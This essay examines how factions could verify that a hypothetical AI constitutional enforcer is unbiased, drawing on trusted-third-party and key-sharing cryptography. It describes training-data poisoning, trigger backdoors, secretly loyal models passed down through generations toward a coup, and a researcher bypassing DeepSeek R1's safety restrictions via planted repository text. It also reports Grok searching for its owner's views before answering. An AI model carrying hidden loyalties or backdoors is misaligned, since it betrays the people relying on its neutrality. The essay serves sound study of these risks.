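# How the governed could verify that an AI constitutional enforcer is neutral

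## What rival factions would need to know about an AI enforcer

An AI constitutional enforcer is an AI system with authority to apply a constitution's rules and act against breaches of them. No country has given an AI this authority. The idea comes from writing about what much more capable AI could make possible, and it appeals most where people distrust one another's judges, because a machine has no family ties to officials. But the people who build and run it may have such ties, so anyone who agrees to live under it needs some way to check that nobody has biased it.

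### Three factions and one constitution

A hypothetical country has just ended a civil war between three factions. The Port holds the capital and the customs house, the Delta grows the food, and the Highlands has the mines. Under the new constitution, each faction receives a fixed share of customs and mining revenue, and none may pay for armed units out of the common treasury unless the other two consent. No faction will accept a court full of the others' judges, so they agree that an AI system will read every budget and official order, rule on whether it breaches the constitution, and carry out the ruling itself. The system can freeze a faction's funds, and it can void an order so that banks and officials stop acting on it. A foreign company builds the system. The Port has the only data centre, so an agency there is the operator, meaning that it runs the enforcer's computers and could change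 what runs on them.

In the second year, the Highlands hires four hundred "forest wardens" and the Delta hires four hundred "canal guards". Both groups carry rifles. The enforcer voids the Highlands' order and lets the Delta's stand. It gives fluent legal reasons for each decision, and they are not absurd, since the wardens patrol a disputed border and the guards patrol a canal. The Highlands wants to know whether it lost on the merits or because somebody arranged for it to lose.

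### Where the idea comes from

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, would let an institution keep one set of goals for millions of years and perhaps far longer. Human institutions drift because founders die and their successors reinterpret the old text. Engineers can copy a digital system exactly, store the copies in many places and compare them with the original, so errors do not pile up. The argument is about whether such stability is feasible, and people who accept it may still think it undesirable.

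The philosopher William MacAskill describes the process more directly in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an article from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Decision-makers write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and then give the AGI the power to do so. MacAskill is not very confident that this will happen, but in a longer Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he counts such institutions among the events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. This persistence has both benefits and drawbacks for the three factions. One drawback is that, unlike a corrupt judge, who eventually retires, a biased enforcer would stay biased for as long as it exists.

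### What a model is, and how someone could bend it

The most capable general AI systems today are built around language models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them to turn a text into a likely continuation. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model better predicts the next word across an enormous collection of text. The result can continue almost any document, whether a bigot's pamphlet or a court judgment. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using a smaller and more carefully chosen body of material, made up of example answers, ratings by people or other models, and sometimes a written statement of principles. Most of what one would call the model's values, such as whom it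 obeys, what it refuses and how it weighs competing considerations, comes from this second stage.

The operator then adds a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that describes the model's job and how it should answer. Users do not normally see it. It doesn't change the model's weights, and an operator can rewrite it in a minute. In the three-faction country, it might contain the constitution and a paragraph on doubtful cases, so anyone who edits that paragraph would in effect be changing the law.

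A model learns its behaviour from data, so tampering is hard to detect afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a changed line of code, while poisoned examples in the training data leave no obvious trace in the finished model. They cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of both 600 million and 13 billion weights. The models only learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the experiment is better evidence of how few documents an attacker needs than of how subtle a hidden behaviour can be. A model of 13 billion weights is also small by the standards of leading models. Banerjee and Aarne describe a lone security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", who left text in public code repositories that the Chinese company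 DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and could then bypass R1's safety restrictions.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Someone at the company could train the enforcer to find no breach in any budget that contains a certain misspelt village name. Tests without the misspelling would all produce honest rulings. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately instilled tendency to advance the interests of a particular actor, called its principal. It may or may not work through a backdoor. An enforcer secretly loyal to the Port might consider how every case affects the Port and favour it only where the bias would pass for judgement. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for this broader kind of loyalty, though models may soon acquire both. They worry least about plain political bias, because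 ordinary testing tends to find it.

The fullest account of where secret loyalties could lead is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Finnveden wrote with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, whose reluctance limits his power. AI systems that replaced them could remove that limit. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such systems would most likely be secretly loyal to an executive at a leading AI company. The executive could have the company's AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to its successor until one reached an army that had vetted only the final product. Auditors might miss the loyalty because their AI tools were weaker than the company's, or because the company had not given them enough access to the model's internals or training data. In April 2025 the three thought it would be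 very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because the work took many skilled people, so their argument depends on AI doing that work instead.

The factions like that the three-faction enforcer could freeze a treasury without anyone's cooperation, but it could also freeze the wrong treasury that way.

### Identity, provenance and disposition

The Highlands would have to establish three things, each by different means, to know whether an AI enforcer is neutral, and a system could pass on any two and fail on the third. Identity is whether the agreed model is the one running. Provenance is whether the company made it as declared. Disposition is whether it treats the factions alike, which assumes they can settle what "alike" means, and that is itself in dispute.

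A failure of identity occurs when the model that makes a ruling is not the one that was examined. Suppose the company built an even-handed model exactly as it declared, but on the eve of the ruling about the wardens, somebody at the operator replaced it with a different one. Every examination of the agreed model was sound, but none of them applies to the ruling.

Or suppose that the agreed model is running and rules evenly, but the company had promised to train it on a set of past disputes that all three factions approved. It left out the disputes from the Highlands because the translations came late. The omission changed nothing, but the Highlands can't know that, and once the story is out nobody will believe the company's next declaration. This failure of provenance damages only trust, but in this country that is serious harm.

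An AI enforcer's disposition can fail to be neutral even when nobody cheats. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from eight companies whether a fictional firm should cut an investment. They told every model to be objective, but varied two sentences of the system prompt that said whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The models also saw that the chief executive would get a bonus if profits met a target. When the firm was about to miss that target, models reporting to the chief executive moved their recommendations 8.1 points towards cutting, on a scale where 100 is a complete cut. The shift was 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5 for those reporting to the board. There was no shift when the decision could not affect the bonus.

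The reporting line therefore accounts for only about four points. That difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold when the comparison is with the auditor alone, and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive. The effect is modest and comes from a business exercise. But two openly stated sentences about accountability produced it, and the factions might well approve a prompt that begins by telling the enforcer it reports to an agency in the Port.

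A faction ultimately cares about the AI's disposition, meaning how it would act in a dispute. Nobody can test the AI on every future dispute, so confidence about new cases has to rest partly on knowing which model is running (its identity) and how it was made (its provenance).

### Being convinced, and knowing that the others are

Even if the Highlands' engineers privately settle all three questions in the enforcer's favour, the Highlands still does not know what the Delta believes. If the Delta suspects the enforcer is rigged, it will start moving money beyond the enforcer's reach before an adverse ruling. The Highlands can foresee this, so it has a reason to move its own money first. An enforcer can fail this way even if it is honest. Forethought makes a similar point about armies, that established democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions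 "and expect others to do the same".

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses arms-control-style agreements in which AI chips could prove to foreign governments that their owner is following agreed rules. In one version, the chips verify compliance but don't enforce it. States comply because each understands that the others will retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves, if it breaks the rules or stops proving that it follows them.

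A secret test that satisfies only the faction that ran it does little to keep the peace, so all three factions need to be able to examine the evidence of the enforcer's neutrality and see the others examine it. A faction that has just lost a ruling also has a motive to claim doubts it does not have, and if the evidence is private, nobody can show that it is bluffing.

### A small precedent: Grok in 2025

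xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both makes and operates the chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. Grok doesn't enforce anything, but its users include people in bitterly opposed political camps, and several times in 2025 they learned after the fact that something had changed its answers.

In February, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone at the company (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line, and fact-checkers at Euronews (2025) tested this by asking Grok again who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Grok named Musk. Under the instruction, it had called him only "a notable contender".

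On 14 May Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement the next day, reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder, which discussed this alongside the February episode, reported that xAI also promised stricter review of changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), posted by Senator John Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers were still asking in July which checks xAI had put in place.

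xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok* (2025), the independent programmer Simon Willison describes paying for a subscription and reproducing the behaviour at his first attempt. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it found Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", it produced a long comparison of both sides. The prompt it recited on request did not mention Musk and called for sources representing all parties. On 15 July xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but identified itself as xAI's product, so it had searched for what xAI or Musk might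 have said. xAI then added a line to the published prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

Publishing Grok's system prompt did let outsiders catch some changes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, shortly before Grok posted antisemitic remarks and invoked Hitler. But xAI itself, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blamed an update to "an upstream code path" on the night of 7 July, meaning software around the model. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the text xAI blamed, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", appeared nowhere in the published history, which xAI was updating by hand. Outsiders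 could therefore use the published file to see what xAI said it was running, but not to confirm that this was what ran, or all of it.

Even a complete prompt could not have revealed the searches for Musk's views because, on xAI's account, no instruction caused them. The fault was in the model's disposition, and it was also a secret loyalty only if someone intended it. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody did, which seems right, but only the training records, which xAI holds, could settle the question.

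Grok was also unusually easy to catch. Anyone could question it as often as they liked, it displayed its searches, and it would recite its instructions, although a recital is only more output from the system under suspicion. When a more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, failed to show its prompt, Willison could not tell whether xAI was hiding something or the display was broken. By contrast, the three-faction enforcer might issue a few hundred rulings a year, each to parties who see only their own case. Grok's users had gained a text they could hold xAI to, but they still had to take xAI's word for everything else. The computer scientist Nick Szabo had this kind of dependence in mind when he called trusted third parties "security holes".

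## The view that any trusted enforcer is a weak point

The phrase comes from Szabo's *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001, last revised 2005), an essay about commerce on the early internet. A trusted third party is an outsider whose honesty a transaction's security depends on, such as the bank that clears a payment or the notary who witnesses a will. The enforcer in the three-faction country is one, and so is everyone who could alter it. Szabo objects to the word "trusted" because it lets a designer present a danger as a safeguard.

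### How an assumption becomes a cost

Szabo defines a security hole as any weakness that makes privacy, property or a contract more likely to fail. A protocol is a fixed set of steps that lets computers deal with one another safely. When designers reach a problem that the steps can't solve, they often write that a trusted party will handle it. This solves the problem only on paper, because the protocol now depends on a real organization whose staff can take bribes, make mistakes or lose their keys, and the designers have not examined those risks.

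The office also costs money. Szabo thinks it usually ends up costing more than everything else in the system, even though the designer treated it as free. Software is cheap to run once it is written, and computing gets cheaper every year, but background checks, audits and lawyers stay expensive. The whole system also breaks down when the office does.

Szabo had helped to build one example, the web's system of certificate authorities. Encryption on the web uses public keys, numbers with which anyone can scramble a message so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. A customer who wants to write privately to a bank needs the bank's public key, and an eavesdropper who substitutes his own key can read everything the customer sends. To prevent this, the designers relied on certificate authorities, companies that check who owns a key and sign a statement saying so. Verisign,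 the most popular, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software added perhaps a few dollars to the price of a program. Verisign also became a gatekeeper, since nobody could run a secure website without a certificate from an authority that everyone's software accepted.

The complaint about price is much weaker now, because the non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015. The complaint about risk has held up better. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

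Szabo sometimes prefers leaving a security gap open to creating an institution to close it. For example, SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, doesn't use certificate authorities, so a user connecting for the first time normally accepts whatever key the other machine offers. Szabo knew of no case in which an eavesdropper had used this gap to violate anyone's privacy. Leaving the gap open is sensible for logins, but that approach doesn't carry over to the three factions, because an attacker would go to much more trouble to get at a country's treasury than to intercept a stranger's first connection.

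### "Is vulnerable to"

Alan Karp, Mark Miller and other computer scientists proposed replacing the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", and Szabo adopted the idea. Saying that the Highlands trusts the agency in the Port sounds like a compliment to the agency, whereas saying that the Highlands is vulnerable to it makes a reader want to check the rest of the agreement. The new wording describes what somebody is able to do, whatever their character, so the Highlands' negotiators can put the agency on their list without accusing anyone who works there.

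For the peace agreement, the list might begin like this.

| The Highlands is vulnerable to | which could |
|---|---|
| the foreign company that builds the enforcer | train it to favour a rival |
| the agency in the Port that operates it | swap the model or rewrite its system prompt |
| the maker of the chips it runs on | build in a way to alter what runs |
| the officials who file the Delta's budgets | describe riflemen as canal guards |
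| the banks | go on paying out of a frozen account |

The last two rows are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with AI. Even a perfectly neutral enforcer could rule wrongly because it was given a false budget, or rule correctly and have a bank ignore the ruling.

Szabo admits that "is vulnerable to" cannot replace "trusts" in one ordinary use of the word. Someone who trusts a piece of body armour because a laboratory has fired bullets at it has evidence that it works, so the substitution would reverse the meaning. The Highlands would like to trust the enforcer in the same way. It is much harder to say whether anyone can run an equivalent test on an AI system than whether they should want to.

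### The corollary

Szabo concludes that "all security protocols have security holes", because no protocol is completely free of assumptions about other people. People who know only the essay's title tend to expect nearly the opposite, a promise that cryptography will do away with trust. Szabo also respects many existing third parties. The card company Visa, the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet and the product tester Underwriters Laboratories let strangers do business with each other, and the economy depends on them. He thinks developing countries that lack such institutions would gain from connecting to them.

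Szabo worries about founding new trusted institutions, which is slow and expensive. A new field needs them because established institutions have become good at one way of working over a long time and can rarely switch to another. By this reasoning, the AI enforcer is in a worse position than a foreign arbitration court with a century of awards. The court is also a weak point, but the factions can read how it has treated people like them.

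Szabo's design method follows from the corollary. The designer first finds every point where the plan relies on a third party and writes down exactly what that party must and must not do, what it will cost, and what could go wrong. The designer then chooses the cryptography that leaves the cheapest and least dangerous third parties, even if the computing becomes clumsier. Szabo says most designers instead chose elegant mathematics first and then assumed whatever trusted parties it needed. Ideally, the design makes the third party unnecessary or, failing that, replaces it with an automatic process that the parties to the agreement run jointly. More often, Szabo expected, a designer would manage to replace one complicated institution with a few simple ones and some mathematics, which he considered a big win.

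He was especially hopeful about remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running so that outsiders can check it against published code. The programmer Hal Finney had used it to build a system that issued digital tokens from a tamper-resistant card. Users still had to trust the card's manufacturer, which had no part in installing or running the token software, so an operator would have needed the manufacturer's help to cheat.

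### Crypto AG, Diella and the Pentagon

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over the second half of the twentieth century. Part of its appeal was Swiss neutrality. Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), drawing on the spy agencies' internal histories, that the American CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company together in 1970. They had it sell rigged machines to most of its customers, and read the messages. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its equipment had exposed its communications, but a company representative flew to Buenos Aires and persuaded the Argentines otherwise. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months, though he had not been told that the machines were rigged.

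The case supports Szabo, though it also shows a limit to the substitution test. Any of those governments could have written "we are vulnerable to Crypto AG", but none could have named the owners, because it didn't know who they were. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the firm's Western connections and never bought from it. They could refuse because they made their own machines, but the Highlands cannot expect the Port to accept an enforcer that the Highlands built.

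In Albania, the weak point is the AI's operator. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's services website, as the world's first virtual minister. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) owns the system, and also maintains the state's databases and manages its IT procurement.

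Three months later anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, who were both placed under house arrest, according to the Tirana Times (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes allegations that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. In August 2026 the director and deputy faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone, and the work on Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The latest report, Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) of 17 November, says that Karçanaj, now the former director, is still under investigation. The High Court lifted her house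 arrest after her lawyers appealed, but she must report to the police twice a month and may not leave the country.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anybody tampered with Diella, and there may not be much to tamper with yet. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told Shehu there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister speaks of bringing AI into procurement only by the following autumn. Rama still has large plans. A headline from Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) reports him saying in November that everything in procurement will pass through Diella. The government says that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, although IntelliNews notes that it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. Rama's promise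 was about the machine rather than the people who run it, who are the subject of the criminal case. If the accusations are true, a Diella that really did judge tenders would have been controlled by the officials it most needed to watch.

In the third case, the Pentagon in 2026 designated Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger its systems. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security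 risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This is very close to Szabo's sentence that uses the word "vulnerable", and it is hard to fault as a description. But any company that trains a model can shape how it behaves, so the argument alone can't explain why the government singled out this supplier. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both rulings can be right, because a real vulnerability can also be used as a pretext. Anthropic was concerned about a different vulnerability. If a supplier hands over a model without conditions, it has no say in what the customer does with it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

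The Highlands could raise the same point about the foreign company. Because the point is true of any company, the other factions could not tell whether the Highlands meant it or was only contesting a ruling it had lost.

### Machines that suspicious groups could share

If no single party deserves to hold the power, the parties can try to hold it jointly. Long before Szabo wrote, the cryptographer David Chaum worked out how they might do this with physical machines. *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups* (Chaum, 1982) begins with a bank's computer, which only the bank controls but four parties depend on. The bank wants to keep its records, the Federal Reserve needs correct totals, the tax authority needs to look up individuals, and the customers want to know who has looked at their records.

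Chaum's solution is a "vault", a small processor and its memory inside a sealed container that erases everything if someone opens it. The vault holds no secrets before it is sealed, so anyone may inspect it then. When sealed, it generates a private key and displays the matching public key outside. The private key leaves the container only in encrypted backups. If the vault is destroyed, a replacement can take over from these backups, but it can open them only with keys that a group of trustees hold. A message with the vault's signature should therefore have come from the vault or from a replacement that the trustees approved.

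That leaves the question of who builds it. One suggestion is to build it in public, at a warehouse full of identical chips. Dice or another random method would decide which chips go into the vault, and any group could take others away and test them to destruction. A cheat would have to corrupt a large share of the stock to have a good chance of getting a bad chip into the vault, and would then have a good chance of being caught.

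Chaum also suggests that every group supply its own copy of each important part. For example, the vault needs random numbers to make its keys. If it adds together the bits from three generators and keeps only whether each sum is odd or even, the result is unpredictable as long as one of the three is trustworthy. Similarly, all the processors receive the same inputs and one supplies the output, but the others can block it before it leaves the container if their own results differ. Each group therefore has to trust only the parts it made.

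The drawback is that any group can stop the whole machine by supplying a bad part. Chaum points out that the processors could vote instead, which would keep the machine running when one fails but would also let the vault ignore an honest processor. In the three-faction country, if each faction's processor can block the enforcer, the Delta can stop the ruling on its canal guards by making its own processor fail. If the processors vote, the Port and the Delta can outvote the Highlands.

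The people who certify a vault must check that its plan is right and that the vault matches the plan. Chaum's design mostly addresses the second check. Chaum's 1979 memo of the same title leaves the correctness of the plan outside its scope and concedes that people "whom others will have to trust" must still certify the vault before it is sealed. This may be tolerable for a bank's ledger, because a programmer can read the plan line by line. The plan for an AI enforcer consists mostly of its weights, which nobody can read that way, so the factions might carefully seal an exact copy of a biased model.

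Szabo's *The God Protocols* (1997) starts from the perfect third party, a deity on everybody's side who takes each person's secret, works out the answer and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers had found a way to imitate part of this, called multiparty secure computation. The participants' computers exchange scrambled messages to carry out a joint calculation, and each participant learns only the result and what they can infer from it and their own input. For example, Alice can enter the most she would pay for a house and Bob the least he would accept. They learn whether a deal is possible without telling an estate agent either figure.

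Szabo lists three limitations. The method was very slow, sometimes needing a network message for a single sum. Designers had to trade off privacy, fairness (nobody gains by seeing the result first) and robustness to people dropping out. The third limitation is the one that concerns a constitution. The shared computer does only what its program specifies, and cannot replace a third party who contributes "insight or knowledge that cannot be provided by a computer". Szabo wrote that in the 1990s, and AI systems can now supply a good deal of insight. But if the parties rely on an AI's insight, they again face the question of who shaped it.

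### What cannot go into the mathematics

Szabo's essay on trusted third parties mentions property titles as a use for databases that many parties hold in common. Titles suit this method because any computer can check whether a transfer is valid. The current owner must have signed it and must not have already sold the land to somebody else. Every computer that checks these conditions will get the same answer, so nobody has to rely on a registrar's judgment.

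A short program could carry out part of the three-faction constitution, paying each faction its fixed share of customs revenue as soon as the customs house reports the total. The rule on armed units is harder to automate. A program could require signatures from the other two factions before the treasury makes a payment, but somebody has to decide which payments the rule covers, for example whether four hundred forest wardens with rifles are an armed unit.

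The strongest reply to the view that trusted parties are weak points to eliminate is that applying a constitution takes judgement, and whoever supplies it is a trusted third party, whether a bench of judges or a machine. A constitution gets much of its usefulness from words such as "armed unit", which cover cases its drafters did not foresee but need judgement to apply. A fixed test could replace the word, but it would be easy to evade. If the test were any body of more than 300 people with firearms licences, the Delta could hire two separate groups of 299 canal guards.

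A defender of Szabo's view would answer that the judge's job can still be made smaller, as his method recommends. If the revenue shares are distributed automatically, nobody needs to trust the enforcer with them, and a biased enforcer has fewer ways to do harm. I find this argument persuasive but limited.

 

Most payments would never come before the enforcer, but the few that did would be the ones the factions might go back to war over.

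The reply also leaves open whether one party must control the judge, since it shows only that somebody has to judge.

### Two keys out of three

Szabo has also written about ways to divide such control. *Designing Trusted Services with Group Controls* (Szabo, 2000) observes that most attacks on trusted services come from insiders. The remedy, long used in banking, is to give a safe two combinations and teach each to a separate group of employees, so that a thief needs an accomplice from the other group. A third group can review the records afterwards. *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims*, also by Szabo, calls this "the principle of required conspiracy" and describes the cryptographic version, a quorum, in which any M of N people can act together but fewer than M cannot.

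The method for splitting a secret so that any two of three holders can recover it goes back to *How to Share a Secret* (1979) by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. If the secret is the number 7, the person splitting it picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step. Its heights at steps one, two and three are 11, 15 and 19. That person gives 11 to the Port, 15 to the Delta and 19 to the Highlands, then destroys the original. Together, the Port and the Highlands can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 a step, and subtract 4 from 11 to get 7. The Port alone can't recover the secret, because lines of every slope pass through its one point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.

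In the three-faction country, the secret would be the key that authorises actions affecting the enforcer, and the factions have to choose which actions need it. Requiring two signatures makes more sense for changes to the enforcer, such as a new model or an edit to the system prompt, than for every ruling. The agency in the Port could then no longer rewrite the paragraph on doubtful cases by itself. If every ruling needed two signatures, the Port and the Delta would sign the order against the Highlands' wardens, but the Highlands would struggle to find a second signature against the Delta's guards. The factions would be back to voting on each other's budgets, which they wanted an enforcer to spare them.

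How much this helps depends on the threshold. Suppose each keyholder has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt and, separately, a one-in-ten chance of being missing or refusing to sign when the enforcer needs an honest repair.

| Signatures needed for a change | Corrupt keyholders can force a bad change | A good change gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| one operator acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
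| all three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Engineers like requiring two of three signatures because it is better than a single operator on both counts. However, the figures hold only if the keyholders go wrong independently. That is mostly true of bank clerks, but factions form alliances. If the Port and the Delta decide to turn the enforcer against the Highlands, they have the two signatures they need, and the chance of that depends on politics, which the figures leave out. Requiring all three signatures protects the Highlands from such an alliance, but gives each faction a veto over every repair.

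The factions could soften the choice by requiring different numbers of signatures for different actions. Restoring the enforcer from an agreed copy after a breakdown changes nothing about how it rules, so two signatures might do. Replacing the model or the prompt could require three. Chaum's memo also describes a cooling-off period, in which the system publishes each request to restart a vault some time before acting on it, so that people who object can try to stop it. A week's public notice of any change to the enforcer would not prevent an alliance between the Port and the Delta, but it would give the Highlands time to move its money or make its case abroad.

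The factions can also share the job of running the model. Each could run the same model in its own data centre, with banks acting on a ruling only when at least two centres issue the same one. The Port's agency could then swap its own copy without changing any outcome. Unlike a vote among separately built enforcers, this arrangement uses the company's one model in all three centres, so all three would share any bias in it.

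Because the keys and data centres are divided in this way, the Highlands no longer has to fear the agency in the Port acting alone. The Port and the Delta can still act together against it wherever two signatures or two data centres are enough, and either can block it wherever the rules require all three. The Highlands is also as vulnerable as before to the chip maker, and to the foreign company, which could have biased the model before any faction received a key.

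## The view that publishing the weights is enough

The company could remove much of that last worry by publishing the enforcer's weights. The Highlands' engineers could then download the model, run it on their own computers and find out what it was like without having to ask anybody.

People who argue for open models usually have customers in mind rather than former enemies. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) notes that when customers can reach a model only over the internet, the vendor can change the model, withdraw the service, log what they send, or add behaviour they cannot audit. A faction under an AI enforcer has the same worries about the operator, and it can't switch to another provider.

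### Degrees of openness

Models described as "open" differ in what they let outsiders check. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download and run its trained weights, and open-source when the developer also releases the training data and code. Claude and the main GPT models are neither, so outsiders can only send questions to the company's service and read the answers.

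| What the company gives out | What a faction can check with it |
|---|---|
| access through a service | how the system answers questions that the faction is willing to let the operator see |
| the weights | how the model answers any question, in private, and how one version differs from the next |
| the weights, training data and recipe | also what the company trained the model on and, in principle, whether that training leads to these weights |

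Few developers release everything in the bottom row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data required by the best-known definition, the Open Source Initiative's. Even that definition requires only a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, Hatta explains, because developers often have no right to redistribute their training data. The factions might need the data itself. "Past disputes under the constitution" would accurately describe a collection that left out every dispute from the Highlands, and the factions could find the gap only by examining the collection. Full openness is possible, at least for a public body. Mozilla mentions a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the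 data and the training code.

The view that publishing the weights is enough asks only for the middle row.

### What a copy is good for

If the Highlands could reach the enforcer only through a service, the agency in the Port would see every question the Highlands' engineers asked and learn which cases worried them. It could also recognise their accounts and answer them with a fairer model than the one that rules on budgets. With the weights on their own machines, the engineers can ask about a budget that the Highlands hasn't yet shown to anyone, repeat the question a thousand times, and keep the results to themselves. Nobody can cut off their access if they find something awkward.

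In the simplest and most useful test, the engineers take the Delta's order for the canal guards, change "Delta" to "Highlands" and the canal to one in the Highlands, leave every other word alone, and see whether the ruling changes. One pair proves little, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days, but a few hundred pairs are enough to estimate how often the swap changes the ruling. If it does so in one case out of fifty, the chance that 150 pairs would show no change is 0.98 to the 150th power, or about 5%. A small team could therefore find a bias of that size in an afternoon, provided its test cases resemble the real ones.

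A copy also lets the factions compare versions. When the company issues an update, the engineers can run the old and new files on the same cases and list the rulings that differ. Comparing the files number by number would show only that something had changed, because a short round of extra training can change almost every weight slightly. The company could not revise the old versions, because thousands of strangers would have copies, whereas xAI kept Grok's published prompts itself.

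### Slant that outsiders have found

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the name-swapping test on ten real models, with China in place of the Highlands. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government, and counted how often the models refused.

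| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers put Chinese cities into the same request, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

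The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so a lopsided result doesn't show who caused it or whether it was intentional. If the Highlands found that its own name lowered its chances, it could likewise show the other factions the gap, but not who caused it.

Counting refusals also misses part of the slant. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, against 2% in English. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, tested the model on questions chosen to detect censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A faction that speaks a minority language should therefore run its own tests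 in that language rather than rely on a foreign laboratory working in English.

In the same evaluation, NIST calls R1-0528, a revision of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model it has tested. NIST had also tested the original R1, so the revision was more censored. Anyone can check this by downloading both versions and comparing them.

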